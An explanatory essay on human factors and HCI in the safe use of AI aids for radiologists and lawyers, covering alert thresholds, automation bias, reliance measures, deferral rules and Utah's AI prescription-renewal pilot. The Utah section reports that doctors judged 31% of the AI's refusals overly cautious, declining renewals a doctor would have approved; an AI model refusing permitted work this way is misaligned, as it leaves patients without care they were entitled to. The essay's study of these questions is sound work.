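# Human factors, human-computer interaction and the safe use of AI in medicine and law

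## What human factors and HCI study, and where errors arise when professionals use AI

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people interact with the other parts of a work system (their tasks, tools, workplace, organisation and colleagues) and the design of that system to suit them. Human-computer interaction, or HCI, is the study and design of how people use computer systems. Both fields are decades older than the AI systems that now suggest diagnoses, find court cases and draft documents for doctors and lawyers, who may accept, change or reject the output. A system in this role is an AI aid, and the professional's review of its output before it takes effect is the human check. How well that check works depends partly on the professional and partly on other people's earlier choices.

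### What each discipline observes, produces and counts as success

The International Ergonomics Association's *Core Competencies in Human Factors and Ergonomics* (2021) defines human factors as the scientific study of interactions between humans and other elements of a system. The association's full definition, reproduced in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of HF/E*, also includes a profession that designs for "human well-being and overall system performance". A human-factors engineer therefore watches people at work, ideally in their own ward or office, and may then change a screen, a procedure, a staffing plan or a training course. The US National Research Council, in another definition the society reprints, defined success as improved productivity, efficiency, safety and acceptance.

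A central idea in human factors is use error, an act or omission by a user that leads to a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. Human-factors engineers treat it as a design problem before they treat it as a personal fault. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps*, on the devices that deliver drugs into a vein, contrasts this systems approach, in which an organisation expects errors and looks for the conditions that cause them, with the "person approach", in which it blames individuals for their errors and then retrains them.

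HCI shares much of this outlook. *Human computer interaction*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, dates the field to the mid-1970s and says it grew out of human factors engineering, computer science, cognitive psychology and graphic design, among other fields. NASA instead lists HCI as one area within human factors. The two communities drew apart in the 1980s, when HCI researchers turned to people who could choose their software, while human factors researchers still mostly studied operators whose jobs required them to use a machine. HCI researchers run experiments, observe users and do fieldwork, and designers turn the findings into prototypes and products. They judge this work by its usability, which the international standard ISO 9241 divides into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. In a hospital, the two fields differ more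 in scope than in method. If a radiologist keeps overlooking alerts, an HCI researcher would probably begin with the alert, and a human factors engineer with the length of the worklist and the number of interruptions.

Engineers, meaning here the machine-learning researchers and software engineers who build, train and test the model and the product around it, observe data and the model's output on that data. They produce a trained model inside working software, and they judge it by its accuracy on cases the model did not see in training. One example is eyonis LCS, a lung-cancer aid that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale in February 2026. Its French maker, Median Technologies, required an "area under the curve" (AUC) above 0.800. AUC is the chance that the software ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance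 and 1 is perfect. The software reached 0.904 on 1,147 patients, 342 of them with cancer (FDA, 2026). No doctor used the output in that test. Median then asked 16 American radiologists to read scans from 480 patients with and without the aid, and their AUC rose from 0.828 to 0.843. The patients differed from those in the first test, so the gap between 0.904 and 0.843 proves little. But the radiologists' small gain measures how much the software helped them, and human-factors engineers and HCI researchers care about this joint performance.

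### A lung scan, from training data to signature

Errors can arise long before the radiologist looks at the screen, and different people control the stages where they arise. Median, the developer of eyonis LCS, made the first choices. It selected the databases of proven cancers and benign nodules on which its engineers trained the models, and it restricted the aid to solid and part-solid nodules between 4 and 30 mm across. The aid does not cover pure ground-glass nodules, which appear as a faint haze, or masses near the root of the lung, so the AI report can be empty even when a patient has one of these cancers.

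Errors also depend on the alert threshold, the score at which the software draws attention to a finding. According to the FDA documents, the software scores each nodule from 1 to 10 and by default displays those scoring 2 or higher. When testing the software alone, Median set the threshold between 3 and 4, where it caught 84.5% of the patients with cancer and correctly cleared 80.3% of those without. Raising a threshold reduces false alerts but increases missed cases. Annalise Enterprise, an aid from the Australian company Harrison.ai, flags suspected strokes on brain CT. Its clearance documents (FDA, 2026) report ten tested settings, five for thin image slices and five for thicker ones. Between the most and the least sensitive thin-slice setting, missed strokes rise from 10.8 to 15.5 in every 100, while false alerts fall from 15.9 to 6.9 in every 100 patients without a stroke.

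The developer's default threshold tends to stay in place unless someone at the hospital revisits it, and there can be good reason to do so. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Heummer and Preuhs (2025) tuned the thresholds of a chest X-ray aid separately for outpatients and inpatients and arrived at values that differed from the vendor's. In *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, staff involved in introducing AI into mammography screening identified the threshold as a risk because the programme would miss cancers if it were set too high and put healthy women through needless follow-up if it were set too low.

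Median also designed the display. The product's report ranks the nodules by score and shows snapshots, diameters and a volume for each one, along with the rate of malignancy that Median observed at that score among its reference patients. The product has no viewer of its own. It sends the report as a file to the hospital's image archive, so the hospital's IT staff help determine where the radiologist sees it.

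The vendor, the hospital and the individual radiologist can each influence whether the radiologist sees the AI's result before forming a view. Median intends eyonis LCS for concurrent reading, with the AI results alongside the original images, so a radiologist may see the score first. A hospital could instead require radiologists to commit to their own assessment before seeing it, as researchers did in a study of another lung-nodule program, Optellum's Virtual Nodule Clinic. Readers in that study estimated the risk of malignancy on a 100-point scale and chose a management option before the software's score was shown (AuntMinnie, *AI aids CT lung screening by assessing suspicious lung nodules*). On an ordinary shift, the individual radiologist probably decides which comes first. A triage aid such as Annalise also changes the order in which patients' scans are read, by moving suspicious scans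 up the worklist without ever lowering a scan's existing priority.

The hospital determines how much time radiologists have to read a scan. Harrison.ai's filing with the FDA cites an American guideline target of 20 minutes from scan to interpretation for stroke, and an example hospital target of two hours for urgent scans outside the stroke pathway. Lung screening scans are less urgent, and the practical limit on reading time is the number of scans the department assigns to each radiologist. The hospital also decides whether to use an AI aid at all. The American College of Radiology (2026) has approved guidance that calls for practices to set up a governance group, test each aid locally before deployment, monitor it for drift (a decline in performance over time) and define rules for stopping its use. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) proposes a similar sequence, from validation on the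 institution's own data to surveillance after deployment.

Finally, the radiologist signs. Median's labelling states that the output does not replace the physician's judgement. The labelling of Rapid NCCT Stroke, the product Harrison.ai compared with its own in the FDA filing, makes clinicians "ultimately responsible for reviewing full images". The radiologist therefore takes responsibility for a chain of decisions, most of which he or she did not make.

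### A legal research question, from database to filing

In a common design for legal research tools, a lawyer types a question, a search engine retrieves passages from a database of judgments and statutes, and a language model uses those passages to write an answer with citations. Often an AI company trains the language model, while a legal publisher decides which courts to include and how quickly to mark a case as overruled. If the publisher is slow, an overruled case looks like good law to everyone who asks about it.

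The closest counterpart to the alert threshold is the publisher's rule for how closely a passage must match the question before the tool uses it, and for when the tool should decline to answer. A loose rule lets the model write a confident paragraph based on little legal authority. This is one cause of hallucinations, which are fluent AI outputs that are false or invented, such as a court case that does not exist. The lawyer may not see a score. The publisher also designs the display, which typically puts the finished answer at the top and the cases behind links. The lawyer could open the judgments first but has little reason to when the answer is already there.

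The firm's staffing and what it can bill, along with the court's filing deadline, limit the time available before a lawyer signs a filing. In US federal courts, by signing, the lawyer certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments have support in existing law or a serious argument for changing it.

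Checking AI output is a different job in law than in radiology. A radiologist who doubts an AI score looks at the same scan again and may still be unsure, whereas a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation and find out whether the case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the point takes longer, and if the search missed a relevant case, nothing on the screen shows the lawyer that it is missing.

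### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead to an error of commission, in which the professional acts on wrong output, as when a radiologist orders more tests for a benign nodule because its score is high, or a lawyer cites the invented case. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the professional fails to act because the system flagged nothing, as when a radiologist misses the ground-glass cancer because the AI report is empty, or a lawyer misses the contrary precedent that the research tool did not return. Harrison.ai's label for Annalise warns that the absence of a notification "should not be viewed as indicating that acute infarct is excluded" (an acute infarct is brain tissue that has died from lack of blood). A sentence in the instructions is arguably a weak remedy for a habit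 of attention, though experiments are needed to establish how strong that habit is in doctors.

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can count it more easily than bias, which is in the mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output.

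Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review of many experiments, in which people with AI did better on average than people without it, but often did worse than the better of the two working alone.

### Measuring reliance: an example of 100 cases

To measure reliance, a researcher needs the professional's first answer, the AI's advice and the professional's final answer for each case. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients, such as whether a scan shows cancer, then sees the AI's answer and may switch. Suppose also that the doctor never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

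| Before the advice | Cases | After the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI both right | 72 | Doctor keeps the answer | 72 |
| Only the AI right | 8 | Doctor switches in 6, stays in 2 | 6 |
| Only the doctor right | 12 | Doctor stays in 7, switches in 5 | 7 |
| Neither right | 8 | Doctor keeps the answer | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | | 85 |

Alone, the doctor scores 84 (72 + 12) and the AI scores 80 (72 + 8). A doctor with perfect reliance would take the AI's answer in all 8 cases where only the AI is right and in none of the 12 where only the doctor is right, and would score 92. Both are wrong in the remaining 8 cases. The doctor in the example scores 85 with the AI, which counts as complementarity because it is one more than the doctor scores alone.

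Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use two ratios for this, which also appear in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

- Relative AI reliance = right switches ÷ all cases where only the AI was right = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75
- Relative self-reliance = right refusals ÷ all cases where only the doctor was right = 7 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.58

Ideally, both would be 1. They determine the final score of 85, which is the starting 84 plus the 6 cases the doctor gained by switching, minus the 5 lost. One more wrong switch would have erased the benefit, and two more would have made the doctor's score lower than with no aid.

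Doctors can reach the same score by relying on the AI in different ways. A colleague with the same first answers could accept the AI's good advice in only one of the 8 cases and resist its bad advice in all 12. The colleague would also finish on 85, with ratios of 0.125 and 1. The first doctor needs help resisting bad advice and the colleague needs help accepting good advice, so a change to the display that helps one could easily harm the other.

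Neither ratio includes the 80 cases in which doctor and AI agreed from the start. Von Felten and colleagues point out that when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or kept to their own judgement. If those cases are counted, the doctor followed right advice in 78 of 80 cases (97.5%, against 75% when only disagreements count) and wrong advice in 13 of 20 (65%, against 42%). The doctor's final answer matches the AI's in 91 of 100 cases, but this shows neither that the doctor obeys the AI blindly nor that the AI is a good product. About 10 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured reliance across all cases in this way, and another 10 used the two ratios, so results from the two groups are not directly comparable.

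Agreement may have effects that the ratios do not measure. In the 8 cases where both were wrong, the AI's support may have stopped the doctor from taking a second look. The method also needs a first answer, which concurrent reading does not provide, so Median had to compare separate readings with and without its aid. The ratios are a sound way to count, but 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments used lay people or crowd workers, for whom a wrong answer has little consequence, rather than doctors or lawyers.

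How much users rely on AI also depends partly on how the system was built. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 online participants to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from a model trained on either balanced data or data with too many dengue cases. The skewed data made it harder for participants to match their reliance to the AI's performance. The sample was small and made up of laypeople, but the result suggests that an engineer's choice of training data can lead to errors that look like poor judgement by the user.

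### The two questions that divide people

Engineers can make the AI's advice correct more often, HCI designers can change how and when it appears, and human-factors engineers can change the tasks, staffing and time around it. These specialists may not all be involved. Median and Harrison.ai both applied an international usability standard, but the American College of Radiology addresses its guidance to physicians, technologists, medical physicists, informatics and IT teams, data scientists and administrators, and does not list human-factors engineers. A consultant anaesthetist in Northern Ireland, interviewed for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, said that people introducing such tools have to consider "cognitive ergonomics", among other things.

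The doctor or lawyer who signs the work is the obvious person to hold responsible for harm, but the developer and the deployer also influence the decision. The developer, which makes the AI system, chooses the training data and usually the threshold and the display. The deployer, which is the hospital, clinic or law firm using the system, sets the pace of work. In 5 of the 100 cases, the doctor had the right answer and gave it up. The doctor signed those decisions, but the developer's system had supplied the wrong advice and the hospital had set how much time there was to question it.

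## The view that better AI is the main safeguard

In the example of 100 cases, a more accurate AI would have given the doctor wrong advice less often, and a perfect one would have left no errors to catch. Supporters of this view hold that safety depends mainly on accurate models, and that the human check should shrink as the models improve. American medical bodies take the opposite position. The American Medical Association uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI assists doctors, and its chief executive, John Whyte, insisted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop.

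### The case for taking doctors out of the loop

The medical journal JAMA published a full statement of the view in August 2026. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors, with or without AI, at five cognitive tasks: eliciting medically relevant information, establishing a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), choosing diagnostic tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Their claim excludes physical work such as surgery and, for now, radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

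Their first premise is that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at all five tasks. For each task, the table gives one result from the studies they cite, as reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

| Task | Test and measure | AI | Physicians |
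|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting information | Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations: favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Differential diagnosis | OpenAI's o3, 377 complex cases: correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% | 15.9% (on 302 of the cases) |
| Choosing tests | Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, 56 difficult cases: cost per case | $2,396 | $2,963 |
| Treatment | Cedars-Sinai's system, 461 real patient cases: optimal recommendation | 77.1% | 67.1% |
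| Chronic disease | Voice-based AI adjusting insulin in type 2 diabetes: median days to the best dose | 15 | more than 56 |

Some of these comparisons are fairer than others. Microsoft's system found the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The treatment and insulin results come from real patients, and the gap in the treatment results is much smaller than in the simulated consultations and the complex cases.

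The second premise is that AI's lead will grow, because models are improving quickly while doctors who rely on them may lose skill. The third is that once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, adding the doctor makes the result worse. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments for this third premise, which depends on trials that compare doctors using AI with AI alone. They attribute the effect partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), three quarters of studies on algorithmic advice found this aversion, and it was strongest among experts. Emanuel and colleagues conclude that doctors who supervise AI to correct its errors will increasingly add errors of their own. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical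 workflows, perhaps many, by 2030.

Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Emanuel's explanation: if the AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to remove one. The example of 100 cases can be used to test this. There the doctor corrected 7 of the AI's 20 errors (35%) and wrongly overruled 2 of its 80 right answers (2.5%), a net gain of five. Now suppose that the AI is right in 9,990 of 10,000 cases and the doctor's habits stay the same. The doctor corrects three or four of the 10 errors and spoils about 250 right answers. If a is the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the doctor corrects and s the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils, the check helps only while

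(1 − a) · c > a · s

With c = 0.35 and s = 0.025, it stops helping once the AI's accuracy passes about 93%.

The arithmetic is correct, but people's habits would probably change. A doctor who learns that the AI is nearly always right will overrule it less often, which lowers s and very likely c. The formula also weights every error equally, although 50 needless blood tests may do less harm than one missed heart attack.

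Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Abe Baker-Butler is a research fellow. The financial interests are a reason to look at which studies the authors counted, though they don't make the argument wrong. The authors dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear AI advantage, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. As epocrates points out, the models behind the favourable results are out of date too. That probably helps the authors' case, since newer models should do better, but it leaves the size of the advantage uncertain.

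### A test on emergency patients' records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested the first premise on real hospital records in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*. For 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, they gave OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians the text available at three points: triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a doctor should see the patient; the emergency doctor's evaluation; and admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and the physicians each listed up to five diagnoses.

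Two other physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The blinding worked, since one scorer answered "can't tell" about the source 84% of the time and the other 94%. Brodeur and colleagues counted a list as a success if it scored 4 or 5, meaning it contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. At triage, the model succeeded for 51 of the 76 patients and the two physicians for 42 and 38. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, the figures were 55, 47 and 40. At admission, they were 62, 60 and 53, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

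*Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, from You Can Know Things, objects that the two physicians compared with the AI were specialists in internal medicine, although headlines called them emergency doctors. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in more detail and reveals other limits. The hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, so the study cannot show whether the model would have recognised a dangerous illness in someone whom the emergency department sent home. From the second stage on, the model also read notes that emergency clinicians had written after examining the patient, including their reasoning about the diagnosis, so the study does not show how the model would have performed at those stages without their work. The scorers were also among the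 study's authors and had decided the correct diagnoses from the full records. According to the *Science* version, they gave the same score to only 54% of the diagnosis lists before reconciling their differences.

Brodeur and colleagues ran five more experiments on written cases with an earlier version of the model, o1-preview. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources. It was not significantly better than doctors at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider early. This result may matter more for safety than the median score.

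The study is good evidence that a model can diagnose well from text. But Adam Rodman, one of its senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that he does not think the technology is capable of replacing doctors. He would use it to spot when a doctor may be heading in the wrong direction.

### How engineers divide cases between a model and a person

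Emanuel's reasoning applies to a doctor who may overrule any output. Engineers also have methods in which software instead decides whether the model or a person should handle each case.

The simplest method relies on calibrated confidence. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of 200 scans on which it is 90% confident, it is right on about 180. A highly accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but makes a calibrated model miscalibrated. Engineers therefore compare the model's confidence with how often it is right on cases held back from training, and rescale the confidence where the two differ. The software can then handle the cases above a chosen confidence and send the rest to a doctor.

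A confidence threshold takes no account of how good the doctor is. If the model is 70% sure of its answer and doctors are right on only 60% of similar cases, sending the case to a doctor makes an error more likely. Learning to defer is a method that corrects for this. Engineers train a rule r(x), where x is the information about a case. If r(x) = 0, the model decides, and if r(x) = 1, the human does. They look for the rule that minimises

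E[(1 − r) · model error + r · human error]

E is the average over all cases, and each error is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The second term is zero when r = 0 and the first is zero when r = 1, so each case adds only the error of the human or the model, whichever decides it. The best rule therefore sends a case to the human whenever the human is less likely than the model to be wrong.

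Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans of three kinds, with these invented error rates:

| Kind of scan | Scans | Model's errors | Doctor's errors | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 12 (2%) | 24 (4%) | Model decides |
| Very small nodules | 250 | 25 (10%) | 50 (20%) | Model decides |
| Scarring from earlier surgery | 150 | 45 (30%) | 18 (12%) | Doctor decides |
| All | 1,000 | 82 | 92 | 55 errors |

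The model alone makes 82 errors and the doctor alone makes 92. With the best rule, they together make 12 + 25 + 18 = 55, and the doctor reads only 150 scans. A plain confidence threshold would reduce errors much less. If it sent the doctor every kind of scan on which the model errs more than 5% of the time, the doctor would also read the small nodules, and the total would be 12 + 50 + 18 = 80.

If the error rates are right, the best rule can't do worse than the model alone, because leaving every case to the model is one of the possible rules. The third premise in the JAMA article is therefore a weaker argument against using the best rule than against having doctors check everything.

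But the error rates may well be wrong. Engineers must train the rule on past cases for which they know both the correct answer and the doctor's decision. Suppose the doctor's 12% error rate comes from a period when he or she read all 1,000 scans. Once the hospital adopts the rule, the doctor sees only the 150 hard ones. The extra time for each might reduce errors, but a long run of hard scans might tire the doctor, or the doctor might take the referral itself as a sign of cancer. If the doctor's error rate on these scans rose to 30%, the 18 errors would become 45 and the total would return to 82, so the rule would not have reduced errors.

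The human error in the formula thus depends on the rule, so engineers cannot estimate it from old records. They have to try the rule with real doctors, record what the doctors do with the cases they receive, and adjust the rule. They must repeat this whenever a model update changes which cases reach the doctors. Human-factors engineers know how to observe people at work in this way, but machine-learning teams may not have planned for it.

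### Removing false citations before a lawyer sees them

In law, the view is most convincing for errors that software can check against a record. Retrieval prevents some of them by giving the model real judgments and statutes to work from. After the model writes a draft, a separate program looks up every citation. If a case does not exist, the program deletes the citation or sends the passage back for rewriting. It can also compare each quotation with the judgment word for word and search the publisher's records for a later decision overruling the case. These checks require no legal judgement, and a program completes them even when a filing deadline is close.

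Even a low error rate matters, because a legal brief contains many citations. If each of 20 citations has an independent 2% chance of naming an invented case, the chance that the brief contains at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 2%.

Checking whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it is harder to automate. A developer can have a second model compare the two, but that model may misread the judgment in the same way as the first. A citation check also cannot find a contrary precedent that the search never returned. Only trials of legal tools can show how many of these errors remain. Lawyers could still spend less time confirming that cases exist and more time reading them.

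### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing the staged removal of human review with real patients. In January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed, and excludes controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the old label or bottle. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It passes complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

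For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second stage, in which the company samples 10% of cases, and a third stage of random sampling. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage.

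In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases the AI had recommended. The doctors judged 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious. So out of every 100 requests, the AI approved about two that neither doctor endorsed and declined about nine that a doctor would have approved.

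These figures are encouraging for a first stage but have some weaknesses. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review. They also judged a recommendation already in front of them, so their agreement may partly reflect automation bias. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company can tune the system to approve more requests. If it does, the software will decide cases it used to pass to a doctor, and the agreement rates from the first stage will no longer apply.

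About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

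The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), however, called in an April letter for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that renewal is not a clerical task, because the patient's condition may have changed or a blood test may be overdue. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's health record, and compared the AI's information with what prescribers routinely have when they renew a prescription.

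Utah has since gone further, adding three pilots in October. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that they cover acne treatment, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne pilot lets AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AI works under physician oversight, with three stages of review.

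### Objections and replies

Most of the evidence for autonomous AI comes from written cases and simulated patients, which is why the cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim unproven. Emanuel agrees that few of the studies involved real care. He told Southwick that a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding back studies in real care. He has a point, since Utah had to relax its own rules before Doctronic could start, but the lack of evidence is still a reason for caution.

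Written cases can also overstate a model's ability because they supply information that someone else has gathered. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models step by step on 29 written cases and found them weakest at the differential diagnosis. Each model failed to produce an appropriate one more than 80% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work. This seems to conflict with o1's success at triage in Boston. The most likely explanation is that the two studies marked answers differently, since Brodeur and colleagues gave full credit to any list that included the right diagnosis.

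In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji doubts that better scores on such tasks would mean healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which an AI aid improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. Emanuel could fairly answer that the trial tested clinicians with AI and not AI alone, but he would still need a trial that measures patients' health to support his view.

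The missing physical examination is a harder problem. Rodman listens for hesitation in a patient's voice, examines the patient and calls other people, and he thinks models are poor at this part of diagnosis. He grants that they are good at questioning patients and combining information that a doctor has collected. The JAMA argument covers only cognitive tasks, so these limits don't contradict it. It is therefore strongest where an examination adds little, as with many repeat prescriptions, and weak for a patient with new abdominal pain.

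Finally, a model may have faults that nobody discovers before it goes into use. Doctors make mistakes too, and Emanuel notes that nobody knows exactly how often, but a fault in a widely used model can affect everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients, until the developer finds it. The usual reply is to keep monitoring, and the Utah figures show how much of it a rare fault would require. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous renewal for one patient in 1,000. There is a 78% chance that the first 250 patients include no such case. Reviewing the next 1,000 would give a 63% chance of finding at least one, though by then the patient would probably have the medicine. If doctors checked only 10% of cases, then for every 10,000 patients they would find on average one dangerous renewal and miss nine, which would go through unless a pharmacist or the patient noticed.

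## The view that human-factors specialists should shape the whole workplace

A pharmacist might catch a dangerous renewal that sampled reviews miss, but only if the pharmacist knows that software issued the renewal, has access to the patient's recent blood tests and has a few minutes to read them. Improving the model doesn't provide any of these conditions. Human-factors specialists therefore argue that safety is a property of the whole work system, and that they should help design all of it.

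### Why an accurate model can still cause harm

The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), the UK's professional body for the field, published a full statement of this view, *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, in September 2021. It starts from the claim that outcomes come from the interactions between the parts of a work system, not from any one part. When a hospital installs an AI system to do one step of somebody's job, the jobs around that step change too.

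CIEHF gives the example of an infusion pump that adjusts a patient's drugs by itself. When a second nurse had to check the dose, the two nurses often used the time to teach and discuss, and they lose that opportunity when the pump does its own checks. The pump also has only the data that somebody has entered. If a doctor gives another drug by hand and nobody records it, the pump may calculate the wrong dose because its records are incomplete.

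The view also draws on "Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. She described how designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to do the rest, monitor the machine and step in when it fails. People are bad at monitoring machines, and when they have to step in, they often must act fast, with less practice and less knowledge of the situation than if they had been doing the task themselves.

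Bainbridge's point is relevant to the proposal by Emanuel and colleagues to let AI work alone. Doctronic's prescribing software in Utah still passes complex or contradictory cases to a doctor. That doctor needs to know what the software has already asked, what the patient answered and why the software stopped. Somebody has to design that handover, however good the model is.

### Google's retinal screening in Thailand

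The best-known case of a good model being used in real clinics involves diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause loss of sight. Researchers at Google Health built a deep-learning system to detect it in photographs of the back of the eye, and on past photographs the system was about as accurate as specialists. Clinics across Thailand then adopted the system, and a Google team led by Emma Beede observed them using it and published the results in 2020.

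According to CIEHF, the team found that the clinics differed widely in how they screened patients and in their lighting, which affected the photographs. The system rejected many photographs as too poor to grade, including some that a human reader could have graded. Staff retook them several times while other patients waited. When the system could not process a patient's photographs, the patient might get an unnecessary referral. Slow internet connections also caused backlogs.

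All of these problems could have arisen even if the model had read every retina correctly. A hypothetical example shows how much they can matter. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 need a specialist, and the model detects 90% of those and correctly clears 95% of the rest. If the model can grade every photograph, the clinic refers 90 people who need a specialist and 45 who don't. Now suppose the model rejects one photograph in five, regardless of disease, and the clinic refers everyone whose photograph it rejects. Of the 800 people whose photographs the model grades, the clinic refers 72 who need a specialist and 36 who don't. It also refers the other 200, of whom 180 don't need a specialist. Needless referrals rise from 45 to 216, although the model is just as accurate on the photographs it grades.

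Engineers could reduce the number of rejected photographs by training the model on darker ones, but they would first have to learn about the lighting, and a better model would not speed up a clinic's internet connection. The study is limited evidence for the human-factors view because the team observed problems but did not measure whether fixing them saved anyone's sight.

### Eight principles and seven risks

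In *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022) summarised the CIEHF paper, which they had helped to write. Designers of AI aids can act on each principle.

| Principle | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Find out what clinicians must notice about a patient, and make sure the AI does not hide it |
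| Workload | Count the work that the AI adds, such as entering data, as well as the work it removes |
| Automation bias | Give users reasons and ways to question the output |
| Explanation and trust | Let users ask why the AI gave an answer and what would have changed it |
| Human–AI teaming | Show what the AI is doing, and plan how it hands a case to a person |
| Training | Teach the AI's weaknesses in paid working hours, and give staff chances to keep their skills |
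| Relationships between people | Check whether the AI draws staff away from patients or from each other |
| Ethical issues | Test for unfair bias, protect privacy and respect patients' choices |

Situation awareness has three levels, which CIEHF illustrates with an anaesthetist who has to perceive the patient's heart rate and breathing, understand why they have suddenly changed, and predict how the patient will respond to a drug. An AI aid that displays only a recommended dose may reduce the effort needed at the first two levels but leave the anaesthetist unable to predict the patient's response.

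Sujan and colleagues suggest that teaming between staff and AI could borrow from the handovers between ambulance crews and hospitals. Some crews report in a fixed order: the patient's age, the time of the incident, how it happened, the injuries, the signs and the treatment so far. An AI aid could hand over a case in a similar format. Sujan and colleagues also want staff to feel safe reporting problems. An AI system can log everything its users do, so a hospital should tell staff how it would use those logs in an investigation. How courts would use the logs is a matter of liability law.

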